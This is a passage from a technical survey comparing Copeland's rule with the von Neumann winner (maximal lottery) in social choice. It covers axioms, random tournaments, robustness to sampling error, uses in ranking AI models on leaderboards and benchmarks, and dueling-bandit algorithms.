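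A committee may also want its choice to stay the same when it narrows the options to a shortlist. In the four-option table, Copeland's rule chooses a and b, but if the committee then compares only those two, a beats b and wins alone. Removing options with no weight leaves the von Neumann winner unchanged, because that lottery still doesn't lose to any remaining option. Brandl and colleagues show that the margin version satisfies a more general condition called agenda-consistency. A lottery that wins in each of two overlapping sets of options must also win in their union, and a lottery that wins in the union must win in each set that contains every option it gives weight to.

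Copeland's rule shares some of the margin version's merits. If every voter prefers option A to option B, the margin version gives B no probability. Copeland's rule never chooses B either, because A beats B and every option that B beats.

### Arguments for Copeland's rule

Zoghi and colleagues chose the Copeland winner because it is "a natural, conceptually simple extension of the Condorcet winner". They were writing about companies that test search rankings on live users, where each comparison costs money and every test must end in a decision. A Copeland winner always exists, and it is an actual option that the company can keep using.

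Brandl and colleagues write that choosing by lottery would be highly controversial in an election such as that for US president, and that many people would see it as a failure of deliberative democracy. They think lotteries are more suitable for small decisions that recur, such as where a group of colleagues has lunch or which song an internet radio station plays next. The probabilities can also stand for shares of something divisible, like a budget or a block of time, in which case no draw is needed.

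They also defend lotteries by noting that the ancient Athenians used them to select officials and considered them characteristic of democracy. They add that the von Neumann winner randomises only when no option beats all the others, which is uncommon in political elections.

Copeland's rule can also produce a tie. It has the advantage of giving a definite answer in tables like those above with eight, nine and 99 options, where a single option has the highest score.

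Copeland's rule also has the advantage of needing only the winner of each comparison. Users of the margin version have to accept that a win by 90 votes to 10 should count for more than one by 51 to 49, and accept exactly how much more. They also have to accept results like the one in the four-option table, where the size of a's win over b decides whether c gets a third of the probability or none. In some settings the margins have no clear meaning, or nobody recorded them. The sign version avoids these problems too, and it is composition-consistent. But it isn't population-consistent, so a user who gives up margins loses half of the axiomatic case that Brandl and colleagues make.

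The Copeland rule is also simple. Anyone who can count can check a score, and a loser can see exactly how many wins short they were. Brandt and colleagues note that the time needed to find the Copeland winners grows only in proportion to the size of the table, and that the rule is monotonic, meaning that a Copeland winner remains one if it turns a defeat into a win. In the margin version, however, an option can lose probability when it wins by more, as in the earlier three-option cycle.

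Like the von Neumann winner, Copeland's rule has a theorem that singles it out. Brandt and colleagues cite Henriet's 1985 characterisation, which uses a different set of axioms. Such theorems show which axioms one accepts by adopting a rule, but not which axioms matter most in a given use.

Berker and colleagues give an efficient procedure that removes the sensitivity to clones. It makes any voting rule composition-consistent, as long as the rule treats all candidates alike. The procedure finds the groups of clones in the voters' rankings, applies the rule to the groups as if each were one candidate, and then applies it within each winning group. With Copeland's rule and the twelve voters above, the three groups form a cycle and all win, and a2 then beats a1. The winners are a2, b and c, the same three candidates as in the von Neumann winner's support.

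The modified rule still elects a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. However, the procedure doesn't preserve monotonicity in general, because moving a candidate up a ballot can change which candidates count as clones. It also recognises only perfect clones, so if a single voter ranks b between a1 and a2, it no longer treats those two as a group.

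## Agreement in random tournaments, elections and other data sets

How often the two rules disagree depends on where the comparisons come from. If a coin flip decides every comparison, the von Neumann winner spreads its probability over about half the options, while Copeland's rule usually picks far fewer. In nearly all the election data researchers have collected, one option beats all the others, and both rules choose it.

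### When coin flips decide

Suppose a fair coin decides each of the K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so that every tournament on K options is equally likely. Scott and Fey (2010), in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*, quote a formula by Fisher and Reeves for the size of the bipartisan set, the support of the sign version. It contains exactly k options with probability

C(K,k) / 2^(K−1) if k is odd, and 0 if k is even,

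where C(K,k) is the number of ways to choose k options out of K. The average size is K/2. With 100 options, the support has between 41 and 59 members about 95% of the time. It has a single member, the Condorcet winner, with probability K/2^(K−1), which is 31% for five options, 2% for ten and less than 0.004% for twenty. The search-ranking tables, where the support never had more than five members, are clearly not like this.

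Brandl proves that every set with an odd number of options is equally likely to be the support, with probability 1/2^(K−1). His theorem also covers the margin version when the margins are random, for example when each is drawn independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. Its main condition is that reversing all the results between any group of options and the rest leaves the table equally probable. This rules out any tendency for some options to be better than others.

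The proof starts with a set S of n options, where n is odd. For S to be the support, its weights must make each member tie with the draw. As shown earlier, a skew-symmetric matrix of odd size always allows a non-zero solution to these equations, but some of its entries may be negative. Reversing the results between a group and the rest of S flips the signs of that group's entries, so all 2^n patterns of signs are equally likely. A pattern and its opposite describe the same solution, so the chance that all the entries have the same sign is 1/2^(n−1). The K − n options outside S must also lose to the draw, each with probability 1/2. Multiplying these probabilities gives a chance of 1/2^(K−1) that S is the support, whatever its size.

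Other ways of narrowing the field exclude even fewer options here. Fey proves in *Choosing from a Large Tournament* that the probability that the top cycle and the uncovered set both contain every option approaches 1 as K grows. Scott and Fey prove the same for the minimal covering set. The earlier results that both rules choose only from the top cycle and the uncovered set therefore exclude no options in almost all large tournaments.

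Copeland's rule almost always eliminates some options, because the options almost never all have the same score. But Fey warns against giving this much weight, since the two highest scores are almost always close together relative to K, the number of options. Each score has the same distribution as the number of heads in K − 1 coin flips. With 100 options, its standard deviation is about 5, and the highest score is typically around 62 out of 99. Even the Copeland winner then loses to about 37 options, so no rule can achieve low-loss agreement.

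Mass agreement is also limited when there is a single Copeland winner but no Condorcet winner. The sign version of the von Neumann winner then gives no option more than a third of the probability, so at least two thirds goes to options that Copeland's rule rejects. With 100 options, the Copeland winner would need about 17 times the average weight in the support to reach a third.

### Score and weight under coin flips

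Scores still give information about the weights. Seedig uses Laslier's result that an option belongs to the bipartisan set exactly when it beats the von Neumann winner of the table without that option. Reversing all of an option's results therefore always moves it into or out of the set. Seedig calls this property local reversal symmetry, and only the bipartisan set has it among the rules he checks.

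In a coin-flip tournament, an option's results are independent of the results among the others. An extra win can only improve its result against the von Neumann winner of the others, so its chance of being in the support never falls as its score rises. By the reversal property, an option with s wins and one with K − 1 − s wins have chances of being in the support that add up to 1. So an option with an above-average score is in the support at least half the time.

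With five options, we can work out the exact chances. Take an option with three wins and one defeat, and look at the other four. Half the time one of them beats the other three, and our option beats that one with probability 3/4. Otherwise, the von Neumann winner of the four is an even draw from a three-option cycle. Our option then beats at least two of the three, so it beats the draw. Its chance of being in the support is (3/4 + 1)/2 = 7/8. Going through all 1,024 tournaments also gives the average weights:

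| Wins, out of 4 | Chance of being in the support | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 29.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Pooling the options of all these tournaments, the correlation between Copeland score and weight is 0.72.

By the same count, the Copeland winners hold 70% of the mass on average, or 56% if we leave out the tournaments with a Condorcet winner. Of the 1,024 tournaments, 320 have a Condorcet winner, which holds all the mass. In another 24, every option has two wins and a fifth of the mass, so the Copeland winners again hold all of it. In the remaining 680, the Copeland winners lose exactly once, and each has a third of the mass, as proved in an earlier section. There is one Copeland winner in 280 of these tournaments, two in 360 and three in 40.

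With five options, the support of the von Neumann winner contains every Copeland winner in every tournament. But when there is no Condorcet winner, an option drawn from the von Neumann winner is a Copeland winner only a little more than half the time.

### Approximate winners with small supports

Allowing a small loss can make the support much smaller than half the options. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) proves that in any election, some random draw from a limited number of candidates loses to no candidate by an average margin of more than ε. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε² and doesn't depend on the total number of candidates. For zero-sum games in general, the known bound also grows with the logarithm of the number of options.

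This theorem holds for margins but not for signs. Scott and Fey show that in almost all large tournaments, for every group of at most ½ log₂ K options, some option beats every member of the group. A draw from such a group always loses to that option, so no fixed number of options is enough for the sign version as K grows.

The two results are compatible even though voters can produce any tournament. McGarvey's construction needs 9,900 voters for 100 candidates and decides every pair by two votes, a margin of about 0.0002 of the voters. When margins are counted, even a draw that always picks the same candidate therefore loses to any other candidate by at most about 0.0002. When only signs are counted, a two-vote defeat counts as much as a unanimous one.

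### Real and simulated elections

For his thesis, Seedig examined the 354 tournaments then in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. All but nine had a Condorcet winner, so the two rules must agree in at least 345 tournaments, or about 97.5%.

The other nine were still far from random. None had more than four options in its uncovered set, although the largest had 242 options in total. Both Copeland's rule and the sign version choose only from the uncovered set. Without a Condorcet winner, the sign version's support must contain an odd number of options, at least three, so in all nine cases it contained exactly three, each with a third of the probability. At most one Copeland winner can have been outside those three. This is inferred from the size of the uncovered set, as Seedig didn't measure the overlap between the two rules directly.

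He also simulated electorates of 51 voters choosing among 5 to 30 options, with 100 runs for each setting. The voters followed several models:

- In impartial culture, each voter's ranking is a random draw in which every possible ranking is equally likely.
- In an urn model, rankings that earlier voters have drawn become more likely for later ones. Seedig used two versions.
- In a Mallows model, a ranking is more likely the closer it is to a reference ranking. He used one reference ranking in one version and a mixture of four in another.
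- In the spatial model, voters and options are points on a plane, and voters prefer the options nearest to them.
- In the Condorcet noise model, each voter's view of each pair agrees with a reference ranking with probability 0.55. A single voter's views may therefore form a cycle.

For comparison, he generated coin-flip tournaments as well.

When the voters had consistent rankings and there were at least ten options, every rule he studied except the top cycle left out at least 75% of the options on average. With ten options, the bipartisan set therefore had at most 2.5 members on average. It has at least three members whenever there is no Condorcet winner, so at least a quarter of these electorates must have had one, compared with only 2% when coin flips decide the pairwise comparisons.

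Copeland's rule was among the rules that chose the fewest options on average in the simulations. The bipartisan set was larger on average, but smaller than the broader sets. Its average size was smaller under the noise model than under coin flips, but still much larger than with consistent rankings. Small sets leave less room for disagreement, but two rules that each choose a single option can still choose different ones.

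### Why a shared ordering brings the rules together

Suppose the options have a true order of quality, and each comparison independently agrees with it with probability q. Three options form a cycle if exactly one or exactly two of the three results go the wrong way in the right places. The chance of this is

q²(1 − q) + q(1 − q)² = q(1 − q).

It is 25% for coin flips, where q = 1/2, and falls to about 5% when q = 0.95.

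Majority voting raises q. In the noise model, a single voter agrees with the reference ranking on 55% of pairs, a majority of 51 voters on about 76%, and a majority of 501 voters on about 99%. With ten options, the top option in the reference ranking beats all nine others about 9% of the time with 51 voters and about 90% of the time with 501. This helps explain why the noise model with 51 voters still gave large supports. A larger electorate removes cycles only if voters lean, even slightly, towards a common order.

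In practice, q also depends on how far apart two options are in quality. If they are nearly equal, each may win about half the time, while the best option will hardly ever lose to the worst. Upsets then happen mostly between neighbours in the ordering, so a typical cycle involves a few options of similar quality. If the cycle is in the middle or at the bottom, neither rule chooses from it. If the top three options form a cycle and each beats every option outside it, both rules choose exactly those three, as in the earlier search-ranking example with 16 rankers.

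Cycles are less common when each voter ranks the options consistently, even if voters don't share an ordering. In impartial culture, no option is better than another, but a voter who ranks a above b is more likely than not to rank a above c. An option that does well in one majority comparison therefore tends to do well in others. With three options and a very large electorate, a Condorcet winner exists about 91% of the time, compared with 75% under coin flips. Seedig found that impartial culture, the urn models and the Mallows mixture gave supports of similar sizes, all smaller than under coin flips.

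### Both rules on evaluations of AI agents

In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) ran both rules on the same data. To rank AI systems that had performed many different tasks, they treated each task as a voter that ranks the systems by their results. Their version of Copeland's rule gives half a point for a tie. For the von Neumann winner, they used the margin version, called the maximal lottery. To get a full ranking, they found this lottery, removed every option in its support, and repeated the process on the remaining options. The table gives the two highest Copeland scores and the first lottery for seven of their data sets.

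| Data | Options and voters | Highest Copeland scores | First maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari games | 8 agents, 54 games | Rainbow 7, Dist-DQN 6 | Rainbow 100% |
| AgentBench | 25 language models, 8 environments | gpt-4 24, claude 23 | gpt-4 100% |
| Chatbot Arena | 20 language models, 33,000 conversations | gpt-4 19, claude-v1 18 | gpt-4 100% |
| HELM, core scenarios | 37 language models, 8 metrics | text-davinci-002 35.5, text-davinci-003 33 | text-davinci-002 64%, text-curie-001 36% |
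| HELM, all scenarios | language models, 39 scenarios | code-davinci-002 38, text-davinci-003 37 | code-davinci-002 100% |
| Adaptive agents, 13 trials | 150 agents, 46 tasks | agent 119 148.5, agent 20 148 | agent 119 96%, agent 113 4% |
| Prompts for summaries | 7 prompts, 5 tasks | prompt 6 6, prompt 3 5 | prompt 6 100% |

The Copeland winner is in the first lottery in all seven cases and has all the probability in five of them. However, none of these tables really tests whether the rules agree, because each has an option that no other option beats. In those five cases, the Copeland winner is a Condorcet winner, so the rules had to agree.

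The two split lotteries come from ties. On the HELM core scenarios, text-davinci-002 beats 35 of its 36 opponents and ties with text-curie-001. Always choosing text-davinci-002 is therefore also a maximal lottery, and the data give no reason to prefer the 64–36 split. But the split affects the full ranking, because the repeated lottery then removes both models in the first round. As a result, text-curie-001 ranks second, ahead of text-davinci-003, whereas Copeland's rule ranks it fourth.

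The Atari results show how arbitrary such splits can be. Two agents, A3C and Duel, tie with each other and beat every agent ranked below them. Once the higher-ranked agents are removed, the lottery gives A3C 98% and Duel 2%. After Lanctot and colleagues added a human player and a random agent to the table, the lottery gave A3C 17% and Duel 83%, although the two still tied and still beat all remaining opponents. Any other split would have been equally valid. Copeland's rule gives the two agents equal scores in both tables.

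Later rounds offer a better test, since they include cycles without ties among the supported options. In the Chatbot Arena data, which consist of people's preferences between two models' answers, nine models remain after the eleven strongest are removed. Among these nine, gpt4all-13b-snoozy is the only Copeland winner, with seven wins and one defeat. It beats RWKV-4-Raven-14B by 2 votes, RWKV-4-Raven-14B beats chatglm-6b by 20, and chatglm-6b beats gpt4all-13b-snoozy by 2. The cycle formula gives weights in the ratio 10 : 1 : 1, so the Copeland winner gets 83% and the other two get 8% each. An even draw from the same three would solve the sign version, so the margins bring the lottery closer to Copeland's choice.

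The rest of the lottery follows the scores less closely. The model chatglm-6b has only four wins out of eight but gets as much weight as RWKV-4-Raven-14B, which has six wins and a tie. A fourth model, oasst-pythia-12b, has six wins but gets no weight.

These weights also depend on how Lanctot and colleagues measure margins. They subtract one model's votes from the other's without dividing by the number of votes for that pair, so a pair compared more often would have a larger margin at the same win rate. Dividing each margin by the number of comparisons could change the weights, but it would not change any Copeland score.

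Changing how much each task counts can also create cycles. When Lanctot and colleagues counted toxicity five times in the HELM core scenarios, and bias and fairness three times each, there was no longer a Condorcet winner. They report that YaLM (100B) came first under seven of their nine voting rules. Agreement would be informative here, but a count across nine rules doesn't show how much of the lottery went to the Copeland winners.

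One of their data sets was too large for them to compare the two methods. It contained 31,049 games of the board game Diplomacy, played by 52,958 people, so a full comparison matrix would have had about 2.8 billion entries. They ranked the players by Copeland's rule and several others, but not by maximal lotteries, and tested how well each ranking predicted the results of games they had held back. Copeland's rule had the lowest error of all the methods they tried, including the Elo ratings used in chess.

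### Accuracy in label ranking

*A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking* also uses both rules on the same comparisons, but it measures their accuracy rather than how often they agree. The task is to predict a ranking of labels, with ties allowed, such as a user's ranking of films. For each case, a decision tree estimates the probability that one label ranks above another, and an aggregation method turns these probabilities into a ranking. The study used 15 synthetic data sets and two real ones, and scored each prediction by its correlation with the true ranking.

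Copeland's rule did much better overall than the maximal lottery. When the study ranked eight methods by accuracy on each data set, Copeland's average rank was 2.68 with complete data and 2.88 with 60% of the label positions missing. The maximal lottery's average ranks were 7.65 and 6.47.

The comparison suits Copeland's rule partly because its scores give every label a position, whereas the lottery ties all the labels with no weight. For example, if one label beats all the others, the lottery puts it first and ties the rest for second. In the study, the lottery often produced one clear top group and too few groups below it. Repeating the lottery, as Lanctot and colleagues do, would separate the lower labels, but the study solved it only once.

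The study also adjusted Copeland's rule to produce more ties. A label earned a full point against another only if its probability of ranking higher exceeded 0.5 by more than a set threshold, and half a point if the two were closer than that. The best threshold on the synthetic data was 0.4, so a label needed a probability above 0.9 to earn the full point. With that threshold, the rule takes some account of margins and may not choose the Condorcet winner. The maximal lottery had no similar setting to tune.

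A model trained on the synthetic data sets chose the threshold for the two real ones. With complete data, Copeland's rule scored higher than the lottery on the algae data set, 0.414 to 0.348. On the film data, the lottery scored higher, 0.411 to 0.265. Copeland's rule would have scored 0.443 with the best threshold for the film data, so the choice of threshold made more difference there than the choice between the two rules.

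## How errors and shifts in the data move each winner

Most comparison tables are estimates, so another sample of votes or a different mix of voters would produce a slightly different table. A Copeland score changes by a whole point when a nearly tied pair flips, but not at all when a 70% win becomes a 90% win. The margin version of the von Neumann winner, by contrast, depends on the size of every margin inside its support. The estimated winners can therefore disagree where the true ones agree, or agree where the true ones disagree.

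### Small margins

Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a margin of 0.01, or 50.5% to 49.5%. The table shows what happens when only the result between a and b changes.

| Margin of a over b | Copeland scores of a, b, c | Weights of a, b, c, margin version |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 0.02 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 |
| −0.01 | 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

By the cycle formula, c's weight is proportional to a's margin over b. Raising a's win rate against b by half a percentage point therefore increases c's weight from a third to a half, while the Copeland scores don't change. If b beats a instead, the cycle breaks and both rules choose b, which now beats both other options.

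Margins this small take a lot of data to estimate. With 10,000 comparisons per pair, the standard error of each margin is about 0.01, as large as the margin itself. Each estimated margin then has a 16% chance of having the wrong sign, and the estimated table has a Condorcet winner about 40% of the time. When it does, the two rules agree on a single option even though the three options are actually tied. Sampling error can therefore raise the measured rate of agreement.

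### Errors that move only one winner

Now suppose that a, b and c form a cycle with margins of 0.5, and that b and c also beat a fourth option, d, by 0.5, while a beats d by only 0.01. The three options in the cycle are all Copeland winners, and the von Neumann winner puts a third of its weight on each. If the estimates wrongly show d beating a by 0.01, a is no longer a Copeland winner. The weights don't change, because an even draw from the cycle still beats d by 0.33 on average.

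The five-option table of Dudík and colleagues shows the opposite case. Its only Copeland winner, d, loses to a by 0.5 and has no weight in the von Neumann winner, but it would have some if it lost by less than 0.4. If the true margin were 0.39 and the estimate 0.41, the true support would include d but the estimated support would not. An error in the other direction would make the two methods appear to agree when they do not. Neither error would change the Copeland scores.

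When the von Neumann winner is unique, every option outside its support loses on average, by some positive amount, to an option drawn from the winner's distribution, so small errors in the outside option's results don't change the winner. With a support of three, the weights depend only on the three margins between those options. A Copeland winner's score, by contrast, depends on all K − 1 of its comparisons, including close ones against options that have no chance of winning.

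### The guarantee is steadier than the weights

Small errors in the table can change the weights a lot, but they can weaken the draw's guarantee only slightly. Suppose no entry in the estimated table is off by more than ε. The draw's average result against any option is a weighted average of entries, so it is also off by at most ε. The estimated result is never below zero, so the true one is never below −ε. In the first example, someone who overestimated a's margin as 0.02 would use the weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Against the true table, that draw loses to b by only 0.0025, winning 49.9% of the time.

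*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) argues that any method of evaluating AI agents should be continuous, and proposes one that is, called Nash averaging. It finds a von Neumann winner from the log-odds of each win instead of the margins, which makes it more sensitive to errors in lopsided results. The paper gives win rates for three Go programs that beat each other in a cycle. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beats one with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version beats Zen in practically every game, and Zen beats the value version 60% of the time. With log-odds, the value version's weight is 79% if "practically every game" means 99%, and 85% if it means 99.9%. With margins, its weight is about 62% in both cases.

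### Resampling a card game

Ramos and Soria (2026), in *From Rules to Nash Equilibria*, tested how far sampling error moves the weights in real data. Their options are 14 types of deck in the Pokémon Trading Card Game, with win rates from tournaments in January and February 2026. They generated 10,000 alternative tables by drawing each win rate from its range of sampling error, and solved each one. (They count a drawn match as a third of a win, so the table is only approximately a zero-sum game.)

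| Deck | Weight in the original table | 95% range | Tables in which it had weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grimmsnarl Froslass | 37.8% | 0–48.4% | 96.5% |
| Raging Bolt Ogerpon | 28.7% | 1.8–32.6% | 98.3% |
| Mega Absol Box | 13.0% | 0–32.9% | 97.3% |
| Gholdengo Lunatone | 0% | 0–34.5% | 40.5% |
| Dragapult Dusknoir | 0% | 0–12.2% | 22.1% |

Only 2.1% of the alternative tables gave weight to exactly the same decks as the original. The three decks at the top of the table nearly always kept some weight, but the amount varied widely. Dragapult, the most popular deck, got no weight in the original or in 77.9% of the alternatives.

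The paper's results for the six most popular decks show how much can depend on one close match-up. Once the effect of draws is removed, Mega Absol beats each of the other five, so both rules choose it from this group. But it beats Charizard Noctowl by only 50.2% to 49.8%, and even the match-up with the most games has a margin of error of ±1.8 percentage points. If the Charizard result were reversed, Mega Absol would still be the only Copeland winner, with four wins, but the von Neumann winner would become a mix of 62% Mega Absol, 38% Charizard and just under 1% Dragapult.

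### A change in the mix of voters

A table with no sampling error still depends on whose preferences it combines. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, illustrate this with three language models and two groups of users. English-language users prefer model 1 to both of the others, and model 2 to model 3. Spanish-language users have a cycle, in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1. Every margin is 0.6, so each winner gets 80% of the votes. The combined table depends on the share of English-language users:

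| English-language share | Weights of models 1, 2 and 3 | Copeland winners |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 40% | 45%, 9%, 45% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 49% | 49.5%, 1%, 49.5% | 1, 2, 3 |
| 51% | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1 |

Below 50%, the von Neumann winner's weights change but the Copeland winners stay the same. At 50%, models 1 and 3 tie, and any draw that gives model 1 at least half the probability and model 3 the rest is a von Neumann winner. On either side of 50%, only one of these draws remains a solution, so a small change in the mix across that point moves half the probability from one model to the other.

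Khalaf and colleagues also worry about how the winner performs within each group. When 51% of users are English-language users, both rules choose model 1, but Spanish-language users prefer model 3 to model 1 by 80% to 20%.

Their alternative, the robust lottery, maximises the worst result over a range of possible mixes. If gₖ is the share of group k and Pₖ is that group's comparison matrix, it chooses the weights w to

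maximise the minimum, over g and b, of Σₖ gₖ Σₐ w(a) Pₖ(a,b).

A radius ρ limits how far the mix of groups can move from the observed one. With ρ = 0, only the observed mix is allowed, which gives the ordinary von Neumann winner. With ρ = 0.1, up to a tenth of the population can move from some groups to others, and with ρ = 1, any mix is possible. The problem is still a linear program, and its size grows with the number of models times the number of groups.

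In the three-model example with ρ = 1, the robust lottery gives model 1 a weight of two thirds and model 2 a weight of one third. Model 2 gets weight because Spanish-language users prefer it to model 3, the only model that beats model 1 in their group. A model drawn from this lottery wins at least 40% of the time against any model in either group, compared with 20% for model 1 alone. No lottery can do better in this example, so the robust lottery loses the guarantee of at least 50% in the combined population. Khalaf and colleagues prove that it also loses population-consistency when there are three or more models. Adding copies of a model still leaves the other models' weights unchanged.

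### Robust lotteries on AI leaderboards

The main experiment uses 37,109 votes from LMArena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. It covers 23 models and groups the votes by prompt language, with 26,172 in English, 4,842 in Polish, 3,530 in Russian and 2,565 in Chinese. The ordinary lottery gives all its weight to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which must therefore beat every other model in the combined table, so Copeland's rule would choose it too. The robust lottery with ρ = 1 divides its weight among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

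Khalaf and colleagues computed lotteries from 80% of the votes and tested them on the other 20%. Increasing ρ reduced overfitting, raised the win rate in the worst-off language group and slightly lowered it in the best-off groups. The ordinary lottery's win rate was about 6 percentage points higher on the votes used to compute it than on the new votes, but with ρ = 1 the gap was about 2 points. They found similar improvements on HUMAINE, a set of comparisons that they grouped by the voters' ethnicity.

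Small samples and chance weaken the evidence that language groups have different preferences. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen groups had opposite preferences 42% to 47% of the time. The most divided pair, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4, had only 86 votes, including 10 in Russian and five in Chinese. If two models were evenly matched in all four languages, English voters would prefer one model and the other three groups the other about one time in eight by chance. There are 253 pairs, so the five most divided would probably include some of these chance splits.

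The theory for choosing ρ doesn't deal with this problem, because it assumes that each group's margins are known exactly and only the groups' shares are uncertain. For four groups and 37,109 votes, its formula gives a radius ρ of about 0.024 at 95% confidence. The robust lottery with ρ = 1 therefore protects against much larger changes in the groups' shares than sampling error would produce.

### How many reversals unseat a Copeland winner

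For Copeland's rule, one can count how many results would have to be wrong. Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, in *Margin of Victory for Tournament Solutions*, define a winner's margin of victory as the smallest number of reversals that removes it from the set of winners. (This is a property of the whole table, unlike the margin of a single comparison.)

A Copeland winner's margin of victory is the smallest number of comparisons that must be reversed to put it behind a rival. If there are several Copeland winners, the margin is always one, because reversing any of a winner's wins puts it behind the others. A sole winner that leads a rival by g wins falls behind that rival after g + 1 reversals, or after g if it beat the rival, because reversing the comparison between the two closes the gap by two. Its margin is the smallest of these numbers over all rivals.

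Displacing a Copeland winner among K options never takes more than K/2 reversals, rounded down. Among the other K − 1 options, the one with the most wins beats at least about half of the rest, so reversing its remaining defeats takes at most K/2 reversals and makes it a Condorcet winner. The same limit applies to the sign version of the von Neumann winner, because that rule also chooses a Condorcet winner alone. Under Copeland's rule, a Condorcet winner reaches the limit when its opponents are evenly matched with one another. Getting a losing option into the set of Copeland winners can take more reversals, up to K − 2.

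Of the 1,024 tournaments on five options, 864, or 84%, have a margin of victory of one. The other 160 have a Condorcet winner, and it takes two reversals to stop it from being a Copeland winner. Reversing just one of its victories leaves it with three wins, so it is still a Copeland winner, but its weight in the sign version falls from 1 to 1/3.

Counting reversals treats a 51% win and a 99% win as equally secure. Brill and colleagues therefore also let each reversal have its own weight, and show that for Copeland's rule it is still easy to find the set with the lowest total weight that changes whether an option wins. If the weight is the margin, unseating d in the five-option table of Dudík and colleagues takes a total of 0.2, the margin of its win over b or c. An error of just over 0.1 in d's loss to a would give d a positive probability in the von Neumann winner. *Margin of Victory for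 Weighted Tournament Solutions* (2024) also allows changes to part of a margin, for rules such as Borda's that depend on margins.

An earlier version of the work, *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019), suggests that in noisy data where every comparison has the same chance of being wrong, counting the sets of reversals that change an option's status gives its probability of winning. The paper leaves the margin of victory for the bipartisan set to later research.

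### When voters have no preference

Voters may also see no difference between two options. *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences* (Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier, 2023) allows "no preference" as a third answer. An option gets one point against another if a preference for it is the most likely answer, and half a point if "no preference" is.

This makes the score less sensitive to some near-ties. If 21% of voters prefer a, 19% prefer b and 60% have no preference, both options get half a point, and they still do if the 21% and 19% are swapped. But it adds a threshold. If 45% prefer a, 44% have no preference and 11% prefer b, a gets a full point. If one voter in a hundred then moves from preferring a to having no preference, a gets only half a point, even though the margin (the share who prefer a minus the share who prefer b) falls only from 0.34 to 0.33.

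With this scoring, the two rules can disagree even when one option has a positive margin over every other. Suppose 40% prefer a to b, 15% prefer b to a and 45% have no preference, with the same figures for a against c. Between b and c, 50% prefer b, 10% prefer c and 40% have no preference. The von Neumann winner puts all the weight on a. But a gets half a point against each of the others, for a score of 1, while b scores 1.5 and is the only Copeland winner. Bengs and colleagues define a Condorcet winner as an option that no other option beats, so there can be several, and here both a and b qualify.

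The margin version also requires deciding how to treat undecided answers. Khalaf and colleagues divide by the votes that express a preference, whereas removing the effect of draws from the card-game table amounts to dividing by all the matches. Gholdengo won 988 matches against Dragapult, lost 813 and drew 266, so its margin is 0.085 if the draws count in the total and 0.097 if they don't. Gholdengo gets a full Copeland point either way, but the weights can change because leaving out draws enlarges some margins more than others.

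## Using Copeland scores to find the von Neumann winner

Measuring a whole comparison matrix takes many noisy comparisons, so it helps to find a winner from only part of it. In 2015, Zoghi and colleagues proposed two fast methods for finding Copeland winners. Because Copeland and von Neumann winners often agree, Dudík and colleagues then asked whether such methods could also speed up the search for the von Neumann winner. They can help, because a Copeland winner and the options that beat it are a good place to start looking, and checking a proposed von Neumann winner requires measuring only a small fraction of the pairs. But noise greatly reduces the saving, and two later methods instead rely on the von Neumann winner's small support for their speed.

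### Two kinds of regret

In each round of the dueling-bandit problem, the learner picks two options and observes which one wins. It doesn't see the comparison matrix, and one result isn't enough to tell which option is better. If a beats b with probability 0.6, b still wins four times in ten, so the learner has to repeat comparisons. It may also compare an option with itself, which gives it no information, but lets it use the option it has settled on. For a search engine, this means showing users a single ranking instead of a mix of two.

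Regret is the total shortfall, over T rounds, from always making the best choice. Zoghi and colleagues measure it in normalised Copeland scores. A round costs twice the highest score in the table minus the scores of the two options compared. Dudík and colleagues measure it in margins. If the learner picks x and y in round t, its regret is

max over b of ½ Σₜ [P(b,xₜ) + P(b,yₜ)],

which is how far the best single opponent would have beaten the learner's choices.

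A learner can have low Copeland regret and high regret in margins, or the reverse. In the even cycle with margins of 1/3, always comparing a with itself causes no Copeland regret, because a is a Copeland winner. But c beats a by 1/3, so the regret in margins is T/3. In the five-option table of Dudík and colleagues, a learner that draws both options from the von Neumann winner loses to no option on average. Its Copeland regret is 1/2 in every round, since d beats three quarters of its opponents and a, b and c each beat half. A regret bound for Copeland winners therefore gives no direct guarantee about the von Neumann winner. A learner with such a bound can help find the von Neumann winner only through what it learns about the table.

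### Finding a Copeland winner

Zoghi and colleagues designed Copeland Confidence Bound (CCB) for small numbers of options. It keeps a range of plausible values for every pair. If a has won a share q of its n comparisons with b by round t, the range for a's true chance of winning is

q ± √(α ln t / n),

where α is a constant above 1/2. With α = 0.51, for example, 400 comparisons give a range of about ±11 percentage points in round 10,000. A share of 65% is then a clear win, but 55% is not. Apart from some random choices that guard against early mistakes, each round goes as follows:

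1. Count how many others each option beats or might still beat, and pick an option with the highest count as the candidate.
2. Among the options whose result against the candidate is unclear, pick the one with the highest upper estimate of its chance of beating the candidate. If every result is clear, pick the candidate itself.
3. Compare the two and update the range.

CCB thus looks for evidence against its current candidate. Once it has settled on a true Copeland winner, it compares that option with itself and adds no Copeland regret.

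The ranges widen slowly as ln t grows, so clear results need occasional rechecking. Rechecking every pair would cost on the order of K² log T comparisons. But to rule out an option, it is enough to show that it has one more defeat than the Copeland winners do. If each Copeland winner has L losses, CCB keeps a list of L + 1 options that beat each non-winner, and rechecks mainly those. Its expected regret is then of the order of

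(K² + (C + L) K ln T) / Δ²,

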